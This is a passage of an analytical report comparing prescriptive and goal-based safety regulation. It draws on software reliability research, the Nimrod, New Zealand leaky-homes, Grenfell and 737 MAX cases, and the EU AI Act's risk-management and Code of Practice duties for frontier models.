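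Butler and Finelli accept this in principle. In their example, a system that receives one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to process it could reach the aviation target with 16 months of testing, if testers skipped the idle time. But a flight control computer receives at least ten inputs a second, which leaves no idle time to skip. Butler and Finelli also warn that slow systems usually do more work for each input, so the 16-month estimate is too optimistic.

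Engineers have also tried using statistical models to project how much less often software will fail as developers find and fix bugs. Butler and Finelli did this with data from an experiment in which the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent over the first six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough for flight control after 23 bugs, but the testers would have to wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd to appear.

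Bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain cause failures only rarely. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. They also report that in tests of a military-style command and control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

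A third approach is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions do fail independently by running 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, in an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

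Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle than others, so two teams who have never met can both forget that a compass heading jumps from 359 degrees to 0. Littlewood and Strigini accept that using several versions makes a system more reliable, but nobody can tell by how much without testing the whole system, which brings back the original problem. Butler and Finelli give an example in which engineers test such a system for a hundred years, see no joint failure, assume the versions fail independently and overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

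Computers have become much cheaper since 1993. Looking back, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that engineers could now simulate very long tests. The weak point is then the test equipment, because the results of a billion simulated hours are only as reliable as the simulator and the program that checks the answers. They also complained that other writers had credited them with a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, which they had never proposed. They thought it would be absurd to apply the same limit to a few lines of code in a reactor and to a national air traffic system.

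Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues that standards are unlikely to demand reliability measurements because engineers can make them in at least one meaningful case but probably not in every case. A supplier who could have measured reliability may then just follow the standard and miss a chance to reduce risk. This is a fair objection to using the one-in-a-billion figure as an excuse not to measure anything. Much safety software falls in the upper half of the table, where a purchaser can obtain results by asking for them.

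### When nobody can measure the result

For the software in the lower half, Butler and Finelli saw two options: lower the required reliability to a level that tests can reach, or stop trying to establish it by experiment. They called neither "very appealing". Britain's nuclear regulator chose the first option. Under its draft guidance from 1991, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. If a plant needed better protection, its designers had to add separate safety mechanisms instead of claiming that the software was more reliable.

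Civil aviation's one-in-a-billion failure target, which Littlewood and Strigini quote, did not count software faults. The committee behind DO-178B, the predecessor of the aircraft software standard DO-178C, had looked for a way to estimate the probability of remaining errors and found none it could trust. It therefore set no numerical target for software and described good development practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini summarised this position as requiring a very low failure probability, then adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove that the software met the requirement. They later admitted that some people had called this summary a caricature.

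That summary is harsh, because careful development may be the best evidence left, and others have since cited Littlewood and Strigini's own arguments in support of DO-178B. Some practitioners whom the two respect go further and think that asking for probabilities at all invites self-delusion. Littlewood and Strigini answered that the argument is still about how often systems will fail. Anyone who says that one set of practices gives better assurance than another is making a claim about accident rates, whether or not they give a number.

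*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the international standard, *IEC 61508*, strongly recommends statistical testing for validating SIL 4 software, even though it also says that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability. According to Littlewood and Strigini, users of the standard still hadn't agreed by 2011 on what a supplier could claim about a system's reliability after following the recommended practices for its SIL.

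### Is evidence about the process any better?

A regulator who falls back on process evidence has to believe that the process produces reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much past success should count towards that belief. If a method has succeeded on all *n* of its earlier projects, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the chance that it succeeds on the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next system falls short, a risk few air passengers would accept.

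The calculation also favors the method by assuming that the next project resembles the earlier ones and that someone can tell which of those succeeded. But if success means one failure in a billion hours, no one has ever been able to check whether a project succeeded.

Proof doesn't fully avoid this problem, because the specification can be wrong, as it was in places on SHOLIS. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. Regulators could use such figures to judge how much confidence to place in a proof, and it's hard to see why they weren't collected during the years when a standard required proof.

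The National Research Council's study found the same gap across the whole field, a "pervasive lack of evidence" about how often software fails, how well development methods work and whether certification schemes help. Its committee called claims of extraordinary reliability based on process alone "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". It also thought that only a tiny proportion of failures came from code that departs from its specification, and that far more came from mistakes about what the software should do and from designs that confuse users. A standard that concentrates on checking code against a specification would therefore miss the causes of most failures.

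The committee wanted developers to make what it called a dependability case, which is like a safety case but can also cover other properties. It thought regulators should treat software as "guilty until proven innocent", but it didn't want them to mandate particular methods, partly because it had too little data to recommend any.

This is a sensible reason for not prescribing a method, but it does not show that the alternative works. The committee said that developers had successfully applied the elements of its approach for more than a decade, but the lack of failure data undermines this claim as it does claims for DO-178B. The committee also thought that a case still needs process evidence, for example to show that the program on the aircraft is the one that the engineers tested.

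### Aviation's good record

Airliners running software built to DO-178B have flown safely for decades. Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, organised a workshop in 2014 on how to find out whether software safety standards work. They later agreed in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that the airliners' record was excellent, but not that it vindicated the standard.

Perhaps the companies that follow the standard are careful ones that would write good software without it. Several people at the workshop thought the best teams would work in much the same way without the standards. Researchers have not measured how compliance relates to safety, and doing so would be difficult because serious failures are rare, the standard has gone through several versions, and some assessors are more lenient than others. Even if DO-178B worked well for the aircraft of the 1990s, it might not work for aircraft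 with more complex, connected or autonomous software.

The National Research Council had suggested another explanation: aviation has an unusually strong safety culture, with close attention to detail and a dislike of risk. It thought much of the benefit of DO-178B might come from the culture that its strict requirements encourage. If so, the standard works, but not for the reasons written in it, and another industry that copied the text might not get the same result. Removing a requirement just because it catches few faults would also be risky, since the habit of meeting it may be what helps.

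The record was also worse than it looked, because a count of accidents would leave out incidents such as one in August 2005 on a Boeing 777 flying from Perth to Kuala Lumpur. The pilot received warnings both that the aircraft was flying too fast and that it was about to stall. A sensor had failed earlier, and the unit that used it had recorded the failure, but because of a software flaw the unit did not check that record after the power went off and on again. The pilot got the aircraft back to Perth.

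Graydon and Holloway call relying on an untested standard an experiment, in which society builds the systems first and finds out later whether they are safe. If nobody collects the right data, the experiment is unplanned and may never answer that question.

### What engineers found in certified code

In at least one case, an aircraft's software was analysed again after the aircraft had been certified. When the Ministry of Defence chose the Lockheed C-130J, it asked for extensive static analysis of the software, and the British company AeroSystems International later analysed all of the aircraft's software systems.

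The results summarised in Praxis Critical Systems' *SPARK* cast doubt on certification as evidence that software is safe. Analysts found significant safety-critical errors in code that had passed at Level A, the strictest level of DO-178B. They also found no statistically significant difference in remaining errors between Level A and Level B code. The choice of programming language mattered much more. Ordinary Ada had about a tenth of the error rate of C, and SPARK had about a tenth of the error rate of Ada.

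Praxis sold SPARK, so a second account is useful. German (2003), in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned*, led a group at the defence research company QinetiQ that advised the ministry on certifying large military aircraft. He pooled results from a range of avionics, including flight controls, engine controls, warning systems and anti-skid brakes, in programs of 3,000 to 300,000 lines. The analysts had traced how data moved through the code, checked that values stayed in range, and compared what the code did with its specification. These are the anomalies they found per thousand lines:

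| Language | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 12.5 (generated automatically) | 26 to 167 | 500 |
| Pascal | – | 50 | 167 |
| Ada | 4.8 (generated automatically) | 25 | 50 |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

The ranking matches the one from the C-130J, although the gaps are smaller. About 1 per cent of the anomalies had safety implications. German estimated that a typical military aircraft has about 500,000 lines of safety-critical software. At the average rate for Ada, that software would still contain some 12,500 anomalies when people were ready to fly it, and about 125 of them could affect safety.

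The table doesn't prove that changing language would produce these gains. The teams that chose SPARK may have been more careful in other ways, and a program that controls brakes may be easier to write than one that manages a flight. German doesn't say how many programs each figure is based on. Some of the anomalies may also never have caused a failure.

German also found no discernible difference between Levels A and B. The levels differ mainly in how much checking they require. At Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, developers must test each condition in a decision to show that it can change the outcome on its own. For example, if a program lowers the landing gear when the aircraft is slow *and* below a certain height, they must show that changing either condition alone changes what the program does. Level B does not require this extra testing, which is expensive.

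The extra testing may achieve nothing, or it may find different faults from those that static analysis finds. German interpreted the result the second way, since he was arguing that developers should do both testing and static analysis. Level A programs may also be harder to write, so that the extra work only brought their faults down to the level of the rest. Without knowing how many programs the analysts compared, we can't tell how large a difference they could have missed.

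Still, the result is bad for anyone who relies on levels. Grading software by risk is supposed to make the strictest grade produce the best software, and in the one comparison available here it did not visibly do so. A regulator would have been guessing if they had accepted the Level A certificate as evidence of fewer remaining faults.

The analysis also gives engineers evidence about the product itself before the software enters service, so they don't have to choose between waiting 342,000 years and trusting the paperwork. German put its average cost at under $13 million per aircraft type, less than 0.4 per cent of the development cost, even when analysts did it late. Independent engineers found about 60 per cent of all the anomalies by reading through the code. But engineers cannot convert a count of faults into a failure rate, because one fault may cause a failure every day and another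 only once in 5,000 years.

### Testing the standards themselves

There is therefore less evidence for choosing between prescriptive and goal-based rules than either side's confidence suggests. Rae and McDermid call the assumptions behind each preference a "worldview". Whether goal-based regulation brings benefits or pitfalls depends on whether the worldview behind it is right.

The evidence so far suggests that people who favour goal-based standards must assume that firms understand their own systems better than a committee could, and that regulators can recognise a bad argument. Those who favour prescription must assume that the committee knows which methods work and that its knowledge will last. Researchers could check each of these assumptions, which could be true in one industry and false in another.

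More recent research has mostly asked for opinions. In *Guided by principles or rules* (2025), Pilbeam, Denyer and Sutliff asked 29 safety professionals about 18 safety practices, each worded both as a rule and as a principle. They thought both kinds were essential, but rated principles as harder to put into practice and more effective in the end, especially in complex situations. The opinions of 29 people can't show which kind prevents more accidents.

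Graydon and Holloway report proposals for several studies that would give better evidence. McDermid proposed using records of bugs and accidents to check whether software built to a higher integrity level really has fewer dangerous faults. This would be a larger and better documented version of the comparison between Levels A and B. Others suggested finding out whether assessors have the skills to judge safety arguments, which is the assumption goal-based regulation most depends on. A researcher could also ask many assessors to interpret the same requirement. If their answers differed widely, even a prescriptive standard would not give the predictability its supporters value.

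Studies of this kind can show that a standard fails but not that it succeeds, because assessors might all agree on a requirement that does no good. Researchers could go further by planting known faults in a program, giving groups of engineers different methods of finding them, and counting the faults each group finds. This suits prescribed techniques better than goal-based standards, because an engineer might volunteer an afternoon to look for planted faults, but few would volunteer the months it takes to write a full safety case.

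The main obstacle is that companies own the data and worry that competitors will copy their methods or that someone will use the records in court. Companies also count defects differently, so their figures may not be comparable. Graydon and Holloway suggest a trusted broker who would collect the records and pass them to researchers with the names removed. They also want standards committees to state, in testable terms, what each standard should achieve. A purchaser as large as a defence ministry could require suppliers to release fault records as part of their contracts.

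## How have goal-based regimes gone wrong?

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, refuelled in mid-air over Afghanistan, caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had entered service in 1969. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod fleet eighteen months before the fire.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, examined the fire and the safety case. Its summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling, collected in a bay low in the fuselage and ignited on a hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, put the temperature of the pipes there at 400 degrees. The bay had no automatic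 fire suppression, and the crew could not reach it.

Most of the wreckage disappeared, and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, said the cause "will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. But a military board of inquiry had already identified the same duct as the probable source of ignition, and British and American accident investigators confirmed its main conclusions.

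The danger had grown over twenty years. BAE's predecessors fitted the original duct in about 1969, added another hot section in about 1979 and made the refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989. In November 2004 a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call".

### The Nimrod safety case

The ministry made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case, the ministry's project team did the third, and the defence research company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

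BAE's engineers listed the fire risk from the duct as hazard H73. But they left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was among them. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the job. The review found that BAE deliberately did not disclose how much work remained.

The project team could have found out by reading BAE's reports carefully, but it did not. It had put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, and it never properly appointed the independent safety adviser who should have audited the work. When it settled the outstanding risks itself, it classed H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ's representatives approved the work without reading any of the reports.

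Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look hard for hazards. The ministry's logistics organisation was also trying to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years, which distracted the people who should have questioned the contractor.

The review calls the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and finds that a competent one would have prevented the accident. That seems right, since the engineers had already recorded the fatal hazard. But a simple design rule against putting hot ducts where fuel can collect might have done as well with less work, because an inspector could have applied it without reading an argument.

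### Why Haddon-Cave kept safety cases

Haddon-Cave recommended that the ministry keep safety cases, rename them "Risk Cases" and stop outsourcing them to industry. The new name was meant to remind people that they were managing risks and should not start by assuming that the aircraft was safe. He also wanted frontline maintainers and operators to have a major role in the cases, whereas almost nobody at the Nimrod's home base had known that its safety case existed.

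He criticised military safety cases in general. He said that consultants wrote enormous documents about aircraft they might never have seen, partly to justify their fees. These documents described old aircraft as designed, ignoring decades of wear, and auditors checked the procedure but not the content. Lord Cullen, who had recommended safety cases after Piper Alpha, heard similar complaints about the railways during his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove crash. One witness told him that auditors "chase paper trails" and seldom ask whether the safety case is any good.

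The review also proposed an independent airworthiness authority. Sedlmayr (2025), a lecture on accidents that changed aircraft certification, credits the Nimrod crash with the creation of an independent military regulator and investigator. The new name for safety cases did not last, and a later military manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, still uses the old one.

One of Haddon-Cave's recommendations looks doubtful. He wanted the regulator to own each Risk Case, and either the regulator or the armed services to write it. This would have stopped the ministry from outsourcing its thinking, but a regulator that owns a safety case is badly placed to reject it.

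### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who had helped run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, thought poor work was only part of the problem. She had advised the American commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. After the spill, many people proposed safety cases for the US offshore industry. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) objects to the basic request a regulator makes when it asks for a safety case.

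People tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, a tendency called confirmation bias. If a regulator asks a firm to argue that its product is safe, the firm's engineers will collect reasons to think so. Leveson (2014), in *NYTimes*, a mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article, adds that reviewers have the same bias. She prefers prescriptive rules based on past accidents. An electrical code, for instance, contains lessons from earlier fires, and Leveson sees no reason to make every project rediscover them.

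She also reported that some American companies promoting safety cases hoped to escape the procedures they already had to follow. These companies were mostly in industries with a poor safety culture.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who support safety cases, call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism, but they reject others, such as the claim that firms only ever write safety cases at the end of development. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that an unbiased safety case is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to produce.

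The evidence that this bias makes safety-case industries more dangerous is much weaker. Leveson wrote that some of these industries, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that she gave no source for this claim and that North Sea data did not support it. He had helped develop the offshore regime at the Health and Safety Executive, so he was defending his own work, but he was right to ask for figures. He also cited a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that the regime had improved how firms identified and controlled hazards. Some firms had never examined their operations so systematically before.

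Leveson cited civil aviation and the US Navy's submarine safety programme as examples of prescriptive regimes that are very safe. Wilkinson thought submarines were a poor comparison for offshore platforms, because one organisation runs a few similar classes of submarine, whereas platforms differ widely and belong to many companies.

In another mailing-list discussion, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, an engineer described companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation certifiers and to safety-case regulators. The engineer saw no systematic bias in how assessors treated it. If this is common, the type of rule may matter less than either side thinks.

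Andrew Rae, McDermid's co-author on goal-based standards, replied to Leveson that he saw no reason why properly used safety cases should be worse than prescription, but he doubted that any industry, except perhaps rail, consistently used them properly. He compared this to a car that is very safe below 40 mph but that everyone drives at 50, so that at some point its owner has to stop calling it safe.

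### Writing down the doubts

Wilkinson proposes countering confirmation bias with a skilled regulator who challenges each case rigorously. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, also relies on outside critics, but wants them to search systematically for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a step in the argument. A reviewer of the Nimrod's safety case might have asked what happens if fuel overflows while the duct is hot. Its writers would then have had to either show why that could not start a fire or change the aircraft.

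Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, build this search into the writing of the case. They suggest that authors consider the opposite of each claim, and even write a rival case arguing that the system is unsafe. They also want authors to ask how likely their evidence would be if the claim were false. One measure they discuss is:

(P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)) / (P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*))

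Here P(*e* | *c*) is the chance of seeing the evidence *e* if the claim *c* is true. The result is near 1 if the evidence strongly favours the claim, and 0 if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements over exact numbers, but an example with invented numbers shows what is wrong with "safe anyway".

Suppose the claim is that the Nimrod's bay cannot catch fire. If the claim is true, 30 years without a fire are certain. If it is false, and the whole fleet would average one such fire every 100 years, the chance of 30 years without one is still e^(−0.3), or 0.74. The measure is then (1 − 0.74) / (1 + 0.74), or only 0.15. BAE's predecessor made the refuelling equipment permanent in about 1989, so only about 15 years of that record described the aircraft as it was in 2004. Using 15 years instead of 30 halves the result.

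However, the Nimrod's engineers had recorded the doubt that mattered most, hazard H73. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that under Assurance 2.0, a case is incomplete until its authors have refuted every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. BAE's work would have failed that test because 40 per cent of its hazards were still open. But the project team could have passed it by classifying H73 as tolerable, which it did.

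*Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore asks authors to record why they raised each doubt and, above all, why they dismissed it, so that a reviewer can check the reasoning. It also warns against "confidence-inflating" doubts, where an author lists many weak objections and answers them all to appear thorough.

Engineers already use some of these methods. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports interviews in which every participant relied on review and 12 (63 per cent) had used arguments designed to defeat a case. The interviews show that the methods are usable, but not how many bad cases they have stopped.

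Rushby worries most that few people will review a one-off safety case. A large community has examined DO-178C, while perhaps only the developer and the regulator will read the case for a particular aircraft. He suggests building most cases from templates that the whole community has scrutinised, which would restore some of what people value in a prescriptive standard.

### New Zealand's leaking homes

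Regulators can also set goals without requiring a safety case. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes how New Zealand replaced its detailed building standards with a performance-based code on 1 January 1993, hoping to make the building sector more innovative and efficient. The code required walls to keep water out well enough and let builders decide how.

Many builders put up houses with flat-faced cladding, little or no roof overhang and untreated timber frames. Water got behind the cladding, could not drain or dry out, and rotted the frames. The code had allowed new methods, as intended, but nobody had tested these features together.

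A builder needed approval from the local council or a private certifier, but often neither could tell from a drawing or site visit whether a wall would still be dry in ten years. *Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* blames weak feedback among the local authorities that applied the code, and says people underestimated how complex the risks were. A frame can rot unseen for years while builders put up thousands more houses the same way.

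*Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimated liability of NZ$11.3 billion, about 6 per cent of a year's national output, and other estimates were nearly three times as high. It reports that many people see the episode as the standard example of how not to do performance-based regulation. The political scientist Peter May argued in 2003 that the regime's main weakness was accountability, because it gave builders and inspectors more discretion without making them answer properly for the results. New Zealand's Building Act of 2004 tightened inspection and introduced licences for builders, but the code remained performance-based.

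### Grenfell Tower

England's building regulations also set goals, supported by official guidance. They require outside walls to "adequately resist the spread of fire", given the building's height and use. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of flats in London, spread to the new cladding and up the building, killing 72 people. The cladding panels had a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely.

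A public inquiry concluded in 2019 that the walls broke the regulation, and its final report in September 2024 examined how they came to be approved. The guidance, known as Approved Document B, allowed designers to rely on a rating called Class 0 for the outer surface of a wall. The rating was based on tests of how flame spreads across a surface and how much heat a product gives off, so a panel with a thin metal face could earn it despite a dangerous core. Government tests in 2001 had shown how violently such panels burned, but officials did not publish the results or remove Class 0 from the guidance.

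The inquiry found that the guidance was badly worded and that many in the industry treated following it as complying with the law. Designers could look up a rating when they should have asked whether a wall would resist fire. In practice, the regime had the weaknesses of prescription, including an outdated test. A clear duty to follow the guidance would have made the government responsible for the result, but the regime had no such duty.

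Hardly anyone asked the broader question. The architect, the contractors and the fire engineer each left it to somebody else, and the fire engineer never completed its fire safety strategy for the refurbishment. The council's building control department certified the finished work without properly examining the design or materials. Manufacturers had also misled their customers about how their products performed in fire tests, which would have deceived many honest checkers too.

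The government responded with both kinds of rule. From December 2018 it banned combustible materials in the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall in England, with a few exceptions. The ban is easy to check, and a designer cannot avoid it by arguing that a design is safe. The Building Safety Act 2022 then required whoever is responsible for an occupied residential building at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall to assess the risks of fire and structural failure and prepare a safety case report for a new Building Safety Regulator. Construction of new buildings of this kind cannot begin until the regulator approves the design.

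It makes sense to combine bans on specific products with a safety argument for each building. Combustible cladding on a tall block of flats is a known danger with a known remedy, so there is little point in inviting every landlord to argue about it. But a regulator cannot tell from a list of banned products whether the fire doors, alarms and escape plan in a particular old building work together.

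### The Boeing 737 MAX

Prescriptive regimes have disasters too. Two new Boeing 737 MAXs crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had designed and tested the aircraft under detailed American airworthiness regulations, and Leveson had given aviation as her example of successful prescription.

Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. On both flights it acted repeatedly on false readings from a single sensor, and the pilots lost control. The software did what Boeing had specified. Rushby had written in 2015 that nobody had traced a serious airliner incident to faulty software, only to faulty requirements, which DO-178C does not cover. MCAS's requirements were faulty, so more checking of the code against them would not have helped.

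The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move the tail at a time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, and that some important FAA officials did not know. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction within seconds. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

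The committee also cited a 2016 internal survey in which 39 per cent of the Boeing employees with delegated authority said they felt undue pressure. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over who could hold such authority.

Two crashes under prescriptive aviation rules and the loss of one Nimrod under a safety case do not show which approach is better. Airliners make tens of millions of flights a year, and very few crash.

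### Who checks, and who can refuse

In all four cases, someone had the authority to refuse approval. The ministry's Nimrod team could have sent the safety case back, the councils in London and New Zealand could have withheld their certificates, and the FAA could have refused to certify Boeing's aircraft. But the checkers often depended on the people who wanted approval. Boeing paid the employees who acted for the FAA, and builders in New Zealand could choose and pay a private certifier. In England, council inspectors competed with private ones for work. The Nimrod team answered to a ministry that needed its aircraft over Afghanistan.

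Regulators need skill as well as independence. Leveson described a European regulator who accepted firms' risk calculations because the systems had become too complex for his staff to understand. When she asked how his staff could know whether the calculations were reasonable, he had no answer. Wilkinson agreed that the regulator's quality was decisive, and thought the British and Australian offshore regulators had better status and pay than their American counterparts.

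Inspectors with the skill to judge safety cases are expensive. By Leveson's count in 2014, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs, and Norway had about 100 specialists, each with a master's degree or equivalent training, for 105 installations. The United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations, or one for every 58. Many American platforms are small and simple, so the difference in supervision is smaller than it looks. Still, an inspector responsible for 58 platforms will not have time to read 58 safety cases properly, but may have time to check that each platform has the right valves. A government that will not pay for more inspectors may therefore get more safety from a short list of fixed requirements.

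## Which frontier AI rules prescribe techniques, and which ask for results?

Most rules for frontier AI tell the developer to assess its own risks, write down what it will do about them, and then do it. In the National Academies' classification, these rules are system-wide means, like a duty to run a safety management programme. Very few rules name a technique, and few require a particular result.

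Only two of the main texts require a developer to conclude before release that the risk is acceptable. One is Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which covers AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and does not apply until December 2027. The other is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which developers can decline to sign. California and New York do not require such a conclusion. A draft bill that the AI company Anthropic has circulated in Congress would require the government to prove that a model was too dangerous.

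### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets duties for AI systems according to what people use them for, and separate duties for general-purpose models according to what they can do. A system counts as high-risk if, for example, an employer uses it to sort job applications or a bank uses it to score borrowers. The same frontier model can power a recipe app and a recruitment tool, but only the recruitment tool is high-risk.

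The European Commission's text of *Article 9* sets out how the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must manage risk. The provider first tries to design out the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It then adds safeguards against those that remain, and gives users information and training. Def Stan 00-56 put these steps in the same order. Under Article 9, the risk that remains after these steps, both from each hazard and from the system as a whole, must be "judged to be acceptable".

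The Act does not define what makes a risk acceptable. Article 9 requires designs that reduce risk as far as is "technically feasible" and, unlike the British ALARP test, doesn't mention cost. Read literally, this is the stricter test, because an engineer can nearly always do more to reduce risk. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called the test in the Commission's original proposal unworkable and urged lawmakers to let providers consider reasonableness, costs and benefits.

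Article 9 of the EU AI Act does include a reasonableness test, but oddly uses it to limit the risks covered to those the provider can "reasonably" reduce through design or information. Read literally, this excludes a serious risk that nobody knows how to reduce, although such a risk could be the best reason not to sell the system.

The provider must also test the system before selling it, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. Suppose a firm decides its recruitment tool may wrongly reject at most one qualified applicant in 100. If the tool passes all 300 randomly chosen applications from qualified people, the firm can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it has met its threshold, by the same arithmetic as for the radar display. But the firm chose both the threshold and the confidence level. Article 9 only requires the thresholds to suit the system's purpose.

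A few clauses are prescriptive. Article 12 requires that the system be able to record events automatically. Article 14 has a rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a watch list. With some exceptions, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it, which an inspector can easily check.

For most high-risk uses other than biometrics, the provider assesses its own compliance and needs no outside approval before selling the system. Public authorities can investigate later. Article 99 of the Act sets the maximum fine for a company at €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

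### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

The Act calls the most capable models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" and presumes that any model trained with more than a set amount of computation is one. Article 55 requires their developers to evaluate the models, including by trying to make them misbehave; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and keep the models and the equipment they run on adequately secure.

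The second duty is the most important and the vaguest. Article 55 does not say how far a developer must reduce a risk, nor does it forbid releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. A developer that halved a very large risk would have mitigated it, and the Commission would have to argue that this was not enough.

The Code of Practice supplies some of what is missing. Independent experts wrote it in a process organised by the Commission, which published it in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. Under Commitment 4, a developer decides in advance how much systemic risk it will accept, using measurable tiers and a safety margin, and releases the model only if it meets those criteria. The developer must explain its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models.

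This is close to a goal-based rule, except that the developer also sets the goal. In the cliff example, the landowner could choose between a rail and a hedge but could not decide how many falls were acceptable.

The Code is more prescriptive on security. It lists measures such as multi-factor authentication, and a developer that leaves one out must replace it with something that achieves the same objective. The 2021 issue of Def Stan 00-55 works similarly.

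Commitment 8 prescribes part of the developer's management structure. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the developer must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that the work is effective. The developer must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission published the report in October 2026, fifteen months after the Code, and included a detailed checklist because this part of Commitment 8 most needed clarification. The Civil Aviation Authority had to add similar guidance to SW01.

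Developers do not have to sign the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance" with Article 55. This could take more work than signing, because nobody has said in advance what would be adequate.

The duties on models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines for the first year. Enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, as EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reported. *Article 101* allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

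| Clause | What it requires | Kind of rule | Who judges compliance | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 (added in 2026) | Safeguards that reliably prevent a system from making sexual images of real people without consent, where this is a foreseeable use | Result, with the means left open | National authority or AI Office | €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| Article 9(5) | Reduce each risk until what remains is acceptable | Result, but the Act sets no level | The provider first, then the authorities | €15 million or 3% |
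| Article 9(8) | Test before sale against thresholds set in advance | Prescribed activity; thresholds left open | Same | Same |
| Article 12 | Automatic event logs | Prescribed feature | Same | Same |
| Article 14(5) | Two people confirm a biometric match | Prescribed procedure | Same | Same |
| Article 15 | "Appropriate" accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Result without a figure | Same | Same |
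| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model, including adversarial tests | Prescribed activity | AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Goal without a stated level | AI Office | Same |
| Article 55(1)(c) | Report serious incidents | Prescribed activity | AI Office | Same |
| Article 55(1)(d) | Adequate cybersecurity | Result without a figure | AI Office | Same |
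| Code, Commitment 4 | Release only if systemic risk is acceptable | Result, at a level the developer sets | The developer, then the AI Office | None of its own; a fine if the developer also breaches Article 55 |
| Code, Commitment 6 | Listed security measures or equivalents | Prescription with alternatives | Same | Same |
| Code, Commitment 8 | Allocate four risk responsibilities | Prescribed management structure | Same | Same |

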